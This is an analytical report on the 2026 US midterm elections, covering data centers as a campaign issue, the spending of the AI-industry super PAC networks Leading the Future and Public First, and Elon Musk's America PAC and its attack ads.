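Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio, repeatedly called the data center boom "a good thing" in 2025. By 8 August 2026 he was calling for a moratorium (Keith, 2026, *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*). That month he also announced a plan that he promised would give residents free electricity, and he held a private town hall to hear complaints. A conservative news site reported that he told the audience his perspective had changed quite a bit since spring 2025.

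Ramaswamy's change of position is good evidence that he thought data centers could hurt him. The race was close. He trailed the Democrat, Amy Acton, by 49% to 50% in the Fox News poll, and Acton won in November. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) lists Ohio with Texas and Georgia as states where Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers ended long periods of Republican control. But Ramaswamy had himself called for a moratorium, so Ohioans had no supporter of unrestricted construction to vote against. Some may not have believed him, given his earlier enthusiasm, and others may have voted on other issues.

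### Wisconsin

OpenAI's $15 billion site in Port Washington was Wisconsin's best-known data center project. In the state's competitive governor's race, both Democrats and Republicans were running television ads about data centers by August.

Francesca Hong, a state legislator seeking the Democratic nomination for governor, called for a moratorium on data centers. Keith noted that Ramaswamy had taken the same position in Ohio, although the two had little else in common. A moratorium appealed to Hong's supporters on the left as a check on big companies, while it let Ramaswamy move closer to voters who had turned against something he had praised.

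David Crowley won the nomination instead of Hong. Believe in Wisconsin PAC spent $634,795 in August on an ad promising that he would "stop AI data centers from making your energy bills skyrocket." The ad listed this promise alongside lower costs and affordable housing, presenting data centers as another cause of high living costs.

The Democrat who wanted to stop data center construction won her primary in Kansas, but the one in Wisconsin lost hers. The candidates in each primary also differed in many other ways, so neither result is a good measure of Democratic voters' support for a moratorium.

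Two of Wisconsin's Republican members of the US House, Bryan Steil and Derrick Van Orden, lost their seats in November. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated both "boosters" of AI based on their votes and public statements. A new Democratic super PAC had run ads about AI against Van Orden.

### Both parties' ads and Tomorrow Together

Both parties attacked data centers. NPR traced more than $45 million in spending between January and August to ads that mentioned them. Over $22 million of that supported Republican candidates, and over $21 million supported Democrats. Democrats spread their money across 127 different ads, compared with 67 for Republicans. More than half of the Republican money went to Georgia. The number of ads mentioning data centers grew from a handful in January to about 164 in August.

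Both parties' ads mostly made the same complaint about tax breaks and electricity bills. Michael Franz of the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, told NPR that Democrats could add environmental concerns to this complaint, and that Republicans could use it to oppose big corporations and a system that "doesn't care about you".

Some of these ads exaggerated. Marcy Kaptur, a Democratic congresswoman from Toledo, accused her opponent, Derek Merrin, of voting for more than $2 billion in tax breaks for data center operators. Signal Ohio traced this to Merrin's vote for the 2017 state budget, a bill with dozens of provisions, one of which slightly loosened the requirements for an existing tax break.

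The super PAC Tomorrow Together attacked the AI industry more broadly. Rob Flaherty, who ran digital strategy for Joe Biden, and Karthik Ganapathy, a former spokesman for Senator Bernie Sanders, started it in September 2026. The group spent $4 million on its first campaign, against four House Republicans in close races, according to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026), which draws on a Politico report. The four were Van Orden in Wisconsin and others in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. All had supported the failed 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI.

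Some of the ads warned that AI chatbots could groom and manipulate children, then blamed the Republicans for trying to block state safety laws. Others linked the incumbents' votes to data centers, lost jobs and even "the end of the world". They ended with the line "Lining their pockets, emptying yours." The group had found in its own polling that a ban on state AI rules was even less popular than data center construction. The result suits a group that wants to talk about AI regulation, but it may explain why data centers were only part of its message.

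On 23 October, the group entered the Senate races with $2.5 million in ads against Husted and Marshall, according to *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026). That equaled less than 2% of the roughly $145 million that ads in the two races had cost in the two weeks to 25 October.

Raw Story names Tomorrow Together's founders but none of its donors. As a super PAC, the group has to disclose its donors to the FEC, but it could wait until 3 December to name anyone who gave after 14 October. Voters in Ohio and Kansas could therefore see its ads, which accused politicians of serving wealthy interests, without being able to find out who had paid for the last ones.

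Flaherty called the House campaign "as much an experiment as it is an ad buy". At least two of its four targets, Van Orden and Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania, lost. The result is difficult to interpret because the group chose seats that were already close, in a year when Republicans were losing close seats across the country.

### How much the issue weighed

The evidence on how people decided is mixed, but many journalists thought the result was clear. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) described voters fighting back against "tech oligarchs", and *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (Miller, 2026) called data centers a clear loser of the election.

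CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from the network's exit polls that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but not their most important issue. Large majorities in every Senate battleground opposed having one in their community, and most of these opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

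By contrast, only 3% of voters in an October NBC News poll chose AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. The two results are compatible, because a person can call several issues major factors but can name only one as the most important. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) adds that a plurality in the NBC poll chose the cost of living, and that electricity prices are people's main worry about data centers. Someone angry about a utility bill might well have picked the cost of living. In the Fox News poll of Ohio, 43% named inflation and high prices as the most important issue in their Senate vote, but that poll did not offer data centers as an answer.

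Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group, published an exit poll by Hart Research three weeks after the election. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on data centers among voters in battleground states. Climate Power has an interest in persuading Democrats to campaign on data centers, and we cannot tell from an advantage on an issue how many votes the issue changed.

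Other evidence suggests that the ads did not help. Shortly before the election, campaign operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* that messages against data centers were performing poorly. *Reason* also cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. *Reason* attributes this to Republicans also having turned against data centers, which made it hard for a Democrat to stand out. It is also possible that Democrats in difficult races, who would have done worse anyway, were more likely to try the message.

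Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI boosters. Republicans in Congress lean toward supporting data centers on average (3.64 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.97 for Democrats), which makes this result less surprising. Showing that they lost because of their support would require comparing them with other Republicans in equally close districts. The magazine's Senate figures don't help much because they are inconsistent, describing two of five defeated senators as 60%.

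The local ballot measures are the best evidence of what people wanted done about data centers, because voters could answer without also choosing a party. Reason counted 41 measures nationwide, just over half of them in Ohio. Most proposed bans, moratoriums or stricter zoning, and opponents of data centers won all but two. Communities with a measure on the ballot were probably more hostile to data centers than average, since someone had to organize to put it there. People who voted for a moratorium in an Ohio town could vote for either Brown or Husted on the same day.

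## Leading the Future and Public First in congressional races

The investors linked to Build American AI also paid for ads about candidates, more openly, through the super PAC Leading the Future. A rival network, Public First, worked against them with money from the AI company Anthropic. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle. The figure comes from a tracker run by Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the technology industry.

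### The two networks and their donors

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. Fairshake had raised a very large fund and spent it opposing candidates who wanted strict regulation and supporting friendly candidates in both parties. The Intercept (2026) reported that Andreessen Horowitz also funded Fairshake, as did two crypto companies it had invested in. Congress passed a major crypto bill after the 2024 election, so the AI investors had some reason to think the method worked.

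Public First launched a few months later to counter Leading the Future. But Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was itself a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws (*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | August 2025 | Late 2025 |
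| Best-known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Super PAC for Democratic races | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republican races | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Aim | One national standard for AI | Stronger safeguards, with room for stricter state laws |

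Andreessen and Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*. These gifts total $75 million, but the group claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Koltai (2026) reports the same total in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, citing FEC filings. The $75 million figure fits the accounts better, since the super PAC had paid out about $52 million by early November and Stan reports that it had just over $20 million left. The $125 million figure may include pledges or gifts to Build American AI.

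Think Big and American Mission each received about $20 million of the $52 million, so Build American AI received at most about $12 million.

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), collects much of Public First's money without naming the donors and passes some of it to three super PACs. By November it had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, and $1 million to a bipartisan committee called Public First PAC. Brad Carson, who heads the nonprofit, said its donors included employees of OpenAI and Google.

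### Anthropic's condition

Anthropic announced its first gift of $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026, and its donations had reached $40 million by November. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the company barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. A spokesman told CNBC that the first $20 million was for educating the public about AI policy.

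Outsiders cannot easily check whether the nonprofit kept to this condition, but the known figures are consistent with it. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports that Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June. Anthropic gave $20 million of that, and the other $60 million could have covered the roughly $24 million that went to the super PACs.

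Anthropic's gift may still have helped the super PACs indirectly. If Public First Action had planned to pay for public education anyway, the gift let it spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Amodei separately gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

### What they want from AI law

The two networks are closer on policy than their spending suggests. Both accept some regulation and want to protect children online. They disagree mostly about whether a federal law should override state laws, which is called preemption.

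Leading the Future wants a single national framework for AI, though Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, denied that the group opposed state laws as such. Public First supports state laws and has fought attempts to preempt them, but Carson said preemption would be natural if Congress passed comprehensive rules. The two sides could therefore agree on a strong enough federal law. Congress had not passed one, and a law that blocked state rules without replacing them would leave AI companies with very few rules written for AI.

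Members of Congress were also arguing about overriding state laws. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Republican, told CNBC that doing so would be the "foundation" of any bill. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, said members of both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing."

### Choosing candidates who were likely to win

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won their primaries. Two had not yet faced voters, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, had lost. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races and lost only one.

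These records are less impressive than they look because many of the candidates were strong favorites. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a tracker built from public filings, lists five candidates with AI super PAC support who won on 19 May. One of them, the Oregon congresswoman Val Hoyle, got 78% of the vote. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, says Fairshake follows a similar "back the winners" strategy, spreading fairly small sums over races that its candidates will win anyway, which rewards loyal politicians and improves its win rate.

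The two networks sometimes backed the same candidate. Defending Our Values reported spending $808,000 to support Kevin Hern, the clear favorite in Oklahoma's Republican Senate primary, and American Mission later added $221,000. The networks disagree on preemption, so they cannot both have expected Hern to take their side. They may have simply wanted goodwill from a future senator.

Public First backed a candidate in a harder race in North Carolina. According to The Nation (2026), Jobs and Democracy spent over $1.6 million in the final week to help Representative Valerie Foushee, a member of the House Democrats' AI commission. Foushee beat her challenger, Nida Allam, who had promised to take on the AI lobby. The network wanted stricter AI rules but helped defeat a critic of the AI industry, presumably because it preferred an ally already working on those rules.

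Both networks mostly paid for positive ads. The main exception was Leading the Future's spending against one New York Democrat, which made up about 31% of the $26.3 million the tracker had recorded for the network by 22 June.

### Alex Bores and the New York primary

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former Palantir employee, co-sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which requires AI companies to publish information about their safeguards and report safety incidents. Before it became law, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties, which brought it closer to a similar law in California. Leading the Future supported the final version but opposed Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stricter one.

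In October 2025, Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in central Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. Democrats nearly always win there, so the primary on 23 June 2026 was likely to decide the seat.

Think Big was the first to spend heavily. Jobs and Democracy caught up only in the final week, as the running totals in the tracker show:

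| Date in 2026 | Think Big against Bores | Jobs and Democracy for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | $3.7 million | $2.5 million |
| 5 June | $6.3 million | $3.5 million |
| 17 June | $7.8 million | $6.9 million |
| 22 June | $8.1 million | $10.8 million |

Later counts put Public First's spending in support of Bores at about $15 million. Sledge puts both networks' combined spending for and against him at $21.3 million, while WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report, puts it at more than $23 million. Rogelberg's total of $27 million and NPR's broadest total of $29 million include spending by other groups. One of them, You Can Push Back, a super PAC launched by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million supporting Bores.

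An early ad against Bores warned that AI legislation like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation." This was Leading the Future's actual objection, but it probably had little appeal for Manhattan Democrats, and other ads attacked Bores over immigration instead. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article, quotes the accusation that he was "enabling ICE and powering their deportations" because he had worked at Palantir, which had contracts with the immigration agency. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir cofounder, was funding Leading the Future.

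According to Winsome Marketing's blog, Public First answered with ads that blamed the attacks on "right-wing billionaires" trying to buy the seat. Bores similarly called his opponents oligarchs who were also funding Trump.

Bores finished second. Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won with 39% of the vote, and Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, came third. Lasher was the favorite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, so he might well have won without any AI money in the race. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

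At most, therefore, Leading the Future helped defeat one supporter of AI regulation, and another supporter won instead. But it may have had a different aim. White told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. Kovacevich similarly thought that Leading the Future wanted politicians to learn that they could become targets if they pushed for regulation without consulting the industry, while Public First wanted them to know that they would have help.

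There is little evidence that the warning worked. *The Influence Machine* repeats a claim from the forum LessWrong that people in Washington were advising members of Congress against taking positions in favor of AI safety. The sources are anonymous, and the general election suggests the opposite. In The Intercept's podcast episode *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge described candidates competing to look like the stronger supporter of AI regulation. Bores said the spending had drawn attention to the issue.

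### Opposite ads for Democrats and Republicans

Koltai's analysis for Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists, covered more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against congressional candidates. Its examples come from Google's public archive of political ads, which names the committee behind each ad. FEC filings show which network funded the committee. The method misses television and mail ads, which were both important in the Bores race.

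The study found that the ads often did not mention AI. Many were about Trump instead, and their message depended on the audience. In Utah, Think Big, a committee funded by Leading the Future, praised the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. In Texas, American Mission, which Leading the Future also funded, called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior".

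Public First's committees did much the same. Defending Our Values ran ads for the Texas Republican Carlos De La Cruz, and Jobs and Democracy supported the Texas Democrat Colin Allred. Koltai found that this network also praised or criticized Trump depending on which voters it wanted to reach.

Other ads had generic political messages. One for Hoyle praised her for "standing up to big pharma" and "fighting for local jobs", according to a syndicated report that ArcaMax carried in June.

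The American Prospect (2026) argued in June that groups with unpopular aims avoid mentioning them and attack their opponents on other grounds. That fits the immigration ads against Bores but is less convincing for Public First, whose ads also often left out AI even though its call for stronger safeguards was popular.

Both networks may have avoided the subject of AI because most voters did not choose candidates based on AI policy. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen faster than any other issue but ranked only 29th out of 39. A group that wants to elect a friendly Democrat could reasonably decide to run ads about Trump instead.

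This makes the ads poor evidence of what voters think about AI. A vote for Gober because he was a "MAGA warrior" was not an endorsement of a national AI standard. Gober, however, could easily find out who had paid for the ad.

### Who received the money

Super PACs should disclose whom they paid on Schedule E, but the entries for Leading the Future usually list only two companies. American Mission sent $17.4 million through Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big sent $21.3 million through Lantern Production Consultants. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day in 2025 and gave mail centers as their addresses.

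Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC in May that Leading the Future's methods hid the consultants and advertising firms that did the work. Leading the Future maintained that its methods were legal. The FEC did not have enough commissioners to act on the complaint, so the question was still unresolved when people voted.

### The Intercept's count

The networks spent much less after the primaries. Sledge counted $50.7 million in primary spending, most of it in races where the outcome was in doubt. By 26 October, eight days before the election, they had spent $8.5 million on the general election. Contested general election races had received 5% of their direct spending.

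The Intercept combined FEC records with independent ratings of how close each race was. The ratings came from FiftyPlusOne, an election analytics site, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future accounted for $7.4 million of the general election money. About $2.3 million of that, or 31%, went to the only competitive race it had entered, in South Carolina, where it supported Senator Darline Graham.

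Because the category contains only one race, the result depends heavily on how that race is rated. White's tracker, for example, counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning toward one party, but not if they rate a party "likely" to win, as White explains in *Election results*. Under a rule like that, moving South Carolina from "lean" to "likely" Republican would have reduced Leading the Future's share to zero.

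The count also ended before the last week of the campaign. By the election, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million on Graham, about 6% of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent over the cycle. Late spending therefore did not change the overall pattern of spending much, unless the groups also spent heavily in other close races.

General election spending up to 26 October was 83% lower than primary spending. The Bores race, which took 42% of the primary money, accounts for part of the drop. Without that race, spending still fell by 71%.

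### Why the networks held back

Sledge's explanation is that the super PACs realized how much the public had come to dislike AI. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told him that the companies had underestimated public anger over data centers and job losses. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew an AI super PAC had helped. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher AI rules, commissioned the poll. The question also told respondents about a donor that many voters would never have heard of.

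The timing fits this explanation only partly. Americans already opposed data centers by 71% to 21% in a Heatmap poll that The American Prospect cited on 10 June. Think Big was buying millions of dollars of ads against Bores that month, so it was evidently willing to spend when the industry was unpopular. It may have become more cautious once opponents began attacking candidates for benefiting from AI money.

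Sledge's explanation is harder to apply to Public First. The group could have presented itself as the side that wanted to control AI, and Carson had planned to be active in 50 to 60 races. Yet it spent nothing on the general election until late October and had spent only $1.1 million by October 26. Perhaps it worried that voters would object to any money linked to an AI company, even one that asked for regulation.

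Much of the decline would probably have happened anyway. In a safe district the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, so a group that wants influence there should spend before the general election. Sledge himself suggested on the podcast that Leading the Future might only want a few allies in Congress, since a small number of members can sometimes stop a bill. Close races also carry a risk for groups that want allies in both parties, because helping one candidate can make an enemy of the other, who may well win.

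Crypto groups took the same risk. Fairshake put about $72 million into four competitive general election races and lost three of them, according to White. That was more than 40% of the $170 million the crypto industry spent on the midterms, while The Intercept's figure for AI was 5%. Leading the Future's donors had copied Fairshake's model but were much less willing to spend on close races, which makes it more likely that the public mood played some part. But crypto groups also had a particular opponent to stop, Sherrod Brown in Ohio, and the AI networks had no comparable opponent in the general election.

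Leading the Future did not appear to be short of money. Its network reported $34 million in cash shortly before the election. Public First's spokesman claimed that its rival was "going dark" and that its biggest backers were leaving. Published accounts include no evidence from him about the backers, but some of the spending was no longer visible. In May, Leading the Future endorsed 16 Republican state legislators and planned to promote them through Build American AI, whose issue ads The Intercept did not count.

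Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's questions, so its own reasons are unknown. Public First's spokesman said only that it was still trying to support strong advocates of regulation. In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Graham's campaign gave other candidates a reason to be wary of such help. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won a Senate seat in a state that is usually safe for Republicans.

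## America PAC's spending across the 2026 Senate races

Elon Musk founded America PAC in 2024 and pays for nearly all of its work. The group supports Republicans and is separate from the Leading the Future network, whose investors looked for allies on AI policy in both parties. Musk also has a stake in AI policy, since his company SpaceX makes AI image and video generators. But in a July article about billionaire donors, Fortune (2026) counted the AI super PACs separately from party giving like his.

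Mesa (2026), in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*, puts Musk's gifts to Republican causes at $445.6 million by 14 October 2026, nearly three times as much as the next-largest donor gave. Of this, $216 million went to America PAC, $168 million to the Senate Leadership Fund and $30 million to the Congressional Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for House Republicans. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, two of Leading the Future's main donors, gave $116.4 million to federal races of all kinds.

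### Musk's break with Trump and his return

Musk launched America PAC in May 2024 to help Donald Trump return to the White House, and gave it more than $70 million that summer, according to Fortune (2024). The group spent more than $260 million on the election. Good Morning America reported that much of the money went to direct mail, canvassing and phone calls, and that America PAC also made nine payments of $1 million each. Including his gifts to other groups, Musk spent more than $290 million in 2024, according to year-end filings (Wright and Leeds-Matthews, *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election*).

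America PAC says it knocked on more than 10 million doors in 2024, but there is some reason to doubt that number. In November, Fortune (2024) cited a Guardian investigation that found paid canvassers claiming visits they never made. Wired had also described canvassers riding in the back of a rented van and facing quotas they couldn't meet. Fortune still called door-knocking arguably the group's most effective work, because turnout for Trump rose in important rural areas.

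After the election, Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a task force for cutting federal spending. He also put $25 million into a 2025 race for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, according to Gizmodo, and the conservative candidate lost. America PAC offered Wisconsin voters $100 each to sign a petition against "judicial activists". WisPolitics' *Filing* reported that the group spent more than $27 million on such "petition incentives" in the first half of 2025, but the group did not specify in its FEC report how much went to Wisconsin.

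In May 2025, Musk promised to do "a lot less" political spending. He then fell out with Trump over the cost of the president's budget bill and talked about starting a third party. By the end of the year he was giving to Republicans again, and in January 2026 he gave $10 million to a super PAC supporting Nate Morris, a Senate candidate in Kentucky. Morris later left the race for a job in the Trump administration.

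America PAC spent $50.2 million in 2025, of which only $87,134 was for independent expenditures, according to an FEC table. That category excludes spending on state court races and paying people to sign a petition.

### The relaunch in July 2026

America PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists no independent expenditures in the first half of 2026 and only $274,171 in cash on 30 June. The group raised $2.1 million in that period, all but $115.50 of it from Musk.

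Most of even that amount was bills paid on the group's behalf rather than new cash. Between April and June, United States of America Inc., an organization that Musk controls, paid $466,599 of the group's bills, including $374,983 for voter data consulting. Mesa describes the organization as a nonprofit, but America PAC's report treats it as a partnership and attributes its contributions to Musk by name, so it does not hide the source of the money as a 501(c)(4) can.

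Axios' *Musk plans massive push for GOP in midterms* (2026) revealed the group's return on 29 July. America PAC would knock on doors, send mail and run digital ads to turn out conservatives, including people who often skip non-presidential elections. Other Republican groups could then concentrate on television. Chris Young, Musk's top political adviser and America PAC's treasurer, would lead the work. Davis's *Elon Musk wades into Maine’s Senate race* (2026) reports that two people told the *New York Times* Musk had authorized $100 million to $120 million in spending.

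America PAC ran its first ads in August, using digital ads in Maine, Michigan and New Hampshire to urge selected people to register to vote. Political Wire (2026), quoting NBC News, reported that some ads only reminded viewers that their state's race could decide control of the Senate.

### The first $800,000

America PAC reported its first independent expenditures of the midterm campaign on 2 September. The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk’s America PAC enters the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) counted 44 items totaling $800,475.74. They covered 18 to 31 August, plus two payments planned for September, according to Martinez's *Elon Musk's Super PAC Dumped $800K Into Battleground Races in August* (2026). CNN's *Elon Musk’s super PAC starts spending to help GOP in midterms* (2026) reported that the money was for printing, a sign that the group was preparing to contact voters directly.

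America PAC spent just over half of the total on the Texas and Maine races. The table uses the amounts in Davis's article, with exact figures for Texas and Maine from The Standard's *Musk super PAC wades into US midterms*.

| Senate race | Republican | August 2026 spending | Share of the first filing | Did Republicans lose the seat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Paxton | $247,595 | 31% | Yes |
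| Maine | Collins | $170,224 | 21% | Yes |
| Ohio | Husted | $105,675 | 13% | Yes |
| New Hampshire | Sununu | $91,459 | 11% | The seat was already Democratic |
| Iowa | Hinson | $54,600 | 7% | Yes |
| Michigan | Rogers | $25,605 | 3% | The seat was already Democratic |
| Alaska | Sullivan | $17,235 | 2% | Not called by 4 November |

The other $88,000 went to House races. It helped Republicans including Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania, whom Tomorrow Together attacked over AI that fall.

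America PAC paid these sums to companies. News reports sometimes described the payments as donations to the candidates, which a super PAC cannot make. In Maine, it paid Red Maverick Media, which was also the main direct mail firm for Susan Collins's campaign. An outside group and a campaign may legally use the same firm, as long as the firm does not pass on or use the campaign's private plans. Collins told reporters that she had known Musk would get involved in campaigns but had not heard about this spending.

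The amounts were tiny for a Senate race. America PAC's first spending in Ohio was $105,675. Senate Majority PAC, the Democrats' main Senate super PAC, had reserved $60 million of television advertising there by July to help Sherrod Brown, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### From $800,000 to $171 million

America PAC's spending grew more than two hundredfold in nine weeks. Some published figures are for Musk's gifts to the group and others are for its spending, so they are easy to confuse.

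| Date in 2026 | Amount | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | $274,171 | America PAC's cash | America PAC |
| 31 August | About $800,000 | Its first independent expenditures for the midterms | Washington Examiner |
| Early September | More than $50 million | Musk's gifts to America PAC | CNN |
| 14 October | $216 million | Musk's gifts to America PAC | Mesa |
| 3 November | More than $171 million | Its disclosed spending | Ecarma |
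| Final weeks and just after the election | $40.9 million | Musk's further gifts, including $3.1 million in kind | Porter |
| After the election | $20 million | America PAC's refund to Musk | Porter |

The last three rows come from *Disinformation, browbeating, and slop* (Ecarma, 2026) and *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed* (Porter, 2026), which reports CNBC's analysis of the post-election filings.

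Most of the $50 million that CNN reported in early September was raised in 2025. America PAC had raised $48.2 million that year and another $2.1 million by June 2026, and had spent nearly all of it. Totals for an election cycle normally include both years, so the $216 million probably includes this $50 million too. If so, Musk gave about $166 million between July and mid-October, and roughly $187 million to the midterm campaign itself after adding his late gifts and subtracting the refund.

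That is well above the $120 million he had reportedly authorized in the summer, though The Daily Wire had said in September that $100 million to $200 million was expected. It also fits the $171 million in spending that Ecarma counted by election day, since the group must also have had staff costs and late bills.

Estimates of Musk's giving to all groups differ too. Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's total of $486 million, which matches the mid-October figure plus the late gifts, without subtracting the refund. CNBC's total was $515 million. Mesa's figure leaves out gifts to organizations that do not report to the FEC, which may explain the gap.

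America PAC's priorities changed as its budget grew. By election day it had entered more than 40 races in at least 17 states, and Ecarma found that it focused its spending especially on attacking the Democratic Senate candidates in Texas, Ohio and Michigan. Michigan had received only 3% of the first $800,000. Maine had ranked second in August, but Ecarma does not list it among the main targets.

America PAC probably spent tens of millions of dollars in Texas. Mesa puts Musk's spending to help Ken Paxton at more than $200 million. Of that, $158 million went through the Senate Leadership Fund and $10 million through Lone Star Liberty PAC, another group supporting Paxton. Most of the remaining amount, which is more than $32 million, probably went through America PAC.

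Of the 106 candidates Musk supported in 2026, 44 lost, according to a BBC count that Porter cites. America PAC was active in only about 40 races, so this count is not the group's own record. By the day after the election, Democrats had taken four Republican seats in the seven Senate races from the August filing. Musk said in November that he felt "pretty foolish" about spending so much, but that the results might have been much worse without his money.

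### Mail, texts and digital ads

America PAC's filings list payments for ads, mailers and texts, according to WIRED, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tracker Reveals Elon Musk’s Midterm Spending* (2026). The PAC also built a field campaign in Texas that, according to Mesa, the Republican Party relied on to get its supporters to vote. *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk’s political influence* (Cameron, 2026) describes the whole $216 million as money for field operations and turnout.

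Ecarma, by contrast, describes the group as a producer of crude attack ads. He writes for Oligarch Watch, a newsletter openly hostile to Musk, but he quotes the ads and links to many of them in Meta's public archive. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a group can aim attack ads at the voters it wants to turn out.

In one of America PAC's Michigan ads, a narrator told viewers, "You haven't voted yet. We know," and warned that their neighbors would find out that they had not voted to stop Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for Senate. The threat was partly a bluff, because public voter records can show whether a person voted but not for whom.

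Another Michigan ad used an AI-generated picture of a football game. A player in a communist-themed uniform runs toward an undefended end zone while a player for "America" relaxes in a recliner. The caption was a warning that "the socialists are running up the score". Like the ad about neighbors, it was aimed at people who already disliked El-Sayed but might not bother to vote.

In Alaska, an America PAC ad claimed that Mary Peltola, the Democratic candidate for Senate, "works for liberal billionaires. Not Alaska." Elon Musk, the world's richest man, paid for the ad.

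The ads in House races were similar:

- In Pennsylvania, an AI-generated video showed looted shops and streets full of garbage as the future under a "socialist America". America PAC ran the same video against two Democrats, Bob Brooks and Janelle Stelson. It blamed "open borders" for some of the damage, although Brooks, a retired firefighter, had promised to secure the border.
- In Colorado, an edited image showed the Democrat Manny Rutinel holding a sign that labeled him a "Radical", beside a hammer and sickle.

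The Colorado ad carried a small-print notice that the image "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". Ecarma treats this as an admission that the group meant to deceive voters, but the notice reads more like a legal disclaimer. Few people would mistake the hammer and sickle for part of a real photograph, though someone scrolling quickly might believe Rutinel had held the sign.

None of these ads took a position on AI policy or data centers. AI was only a tool for making their pictures and video, and the Pennsylvania ad acknowledged its use with the words "Generated with synthetic media". Ecarma suggests that the speed and low cost of this method helped America PAC advertise in dozens of races.

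### How one payment can count as half an attack

The share of America PAC's independent expenditures labeled "oppose" is hard to interpret because the group has sometimes split a single payment between the two candidates in a race.

In October 2024, for example, it paid a company $53,858 for digital advertising in Alaska's House race. America PAC (2024) listed half under Nick Begich, the Republican, and half under Peltola, then his opponent. In the presidential race, America PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2024), from the day before the election, also lists $40,000 under Trump and $40,000 under Kamala Harris, both paid to the same canvassing firm on the same day. By then the group had spent $152.7 million on the presidential race.

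It is reasonable to report a payment as half support and half opposition when a canvasser praises Trump and criticizes Harris in the same conversation. But a group that splits every payment this way will have an attack share of 50%, even if its canvassers mostly praise the Republican. Only a share well above half would be good evidence that a group prefers attacks.

News reports on the August 2026 spending do not show whether America PAC split its payments again, so the share spent on attacks is unknown in Texas and the other states. The Washington Examiner lists $123,000 for Paxton's campaign as the largest single item, and CNN describes all of the Texas money as aid to him. Davis gives only one total for each Senate race.

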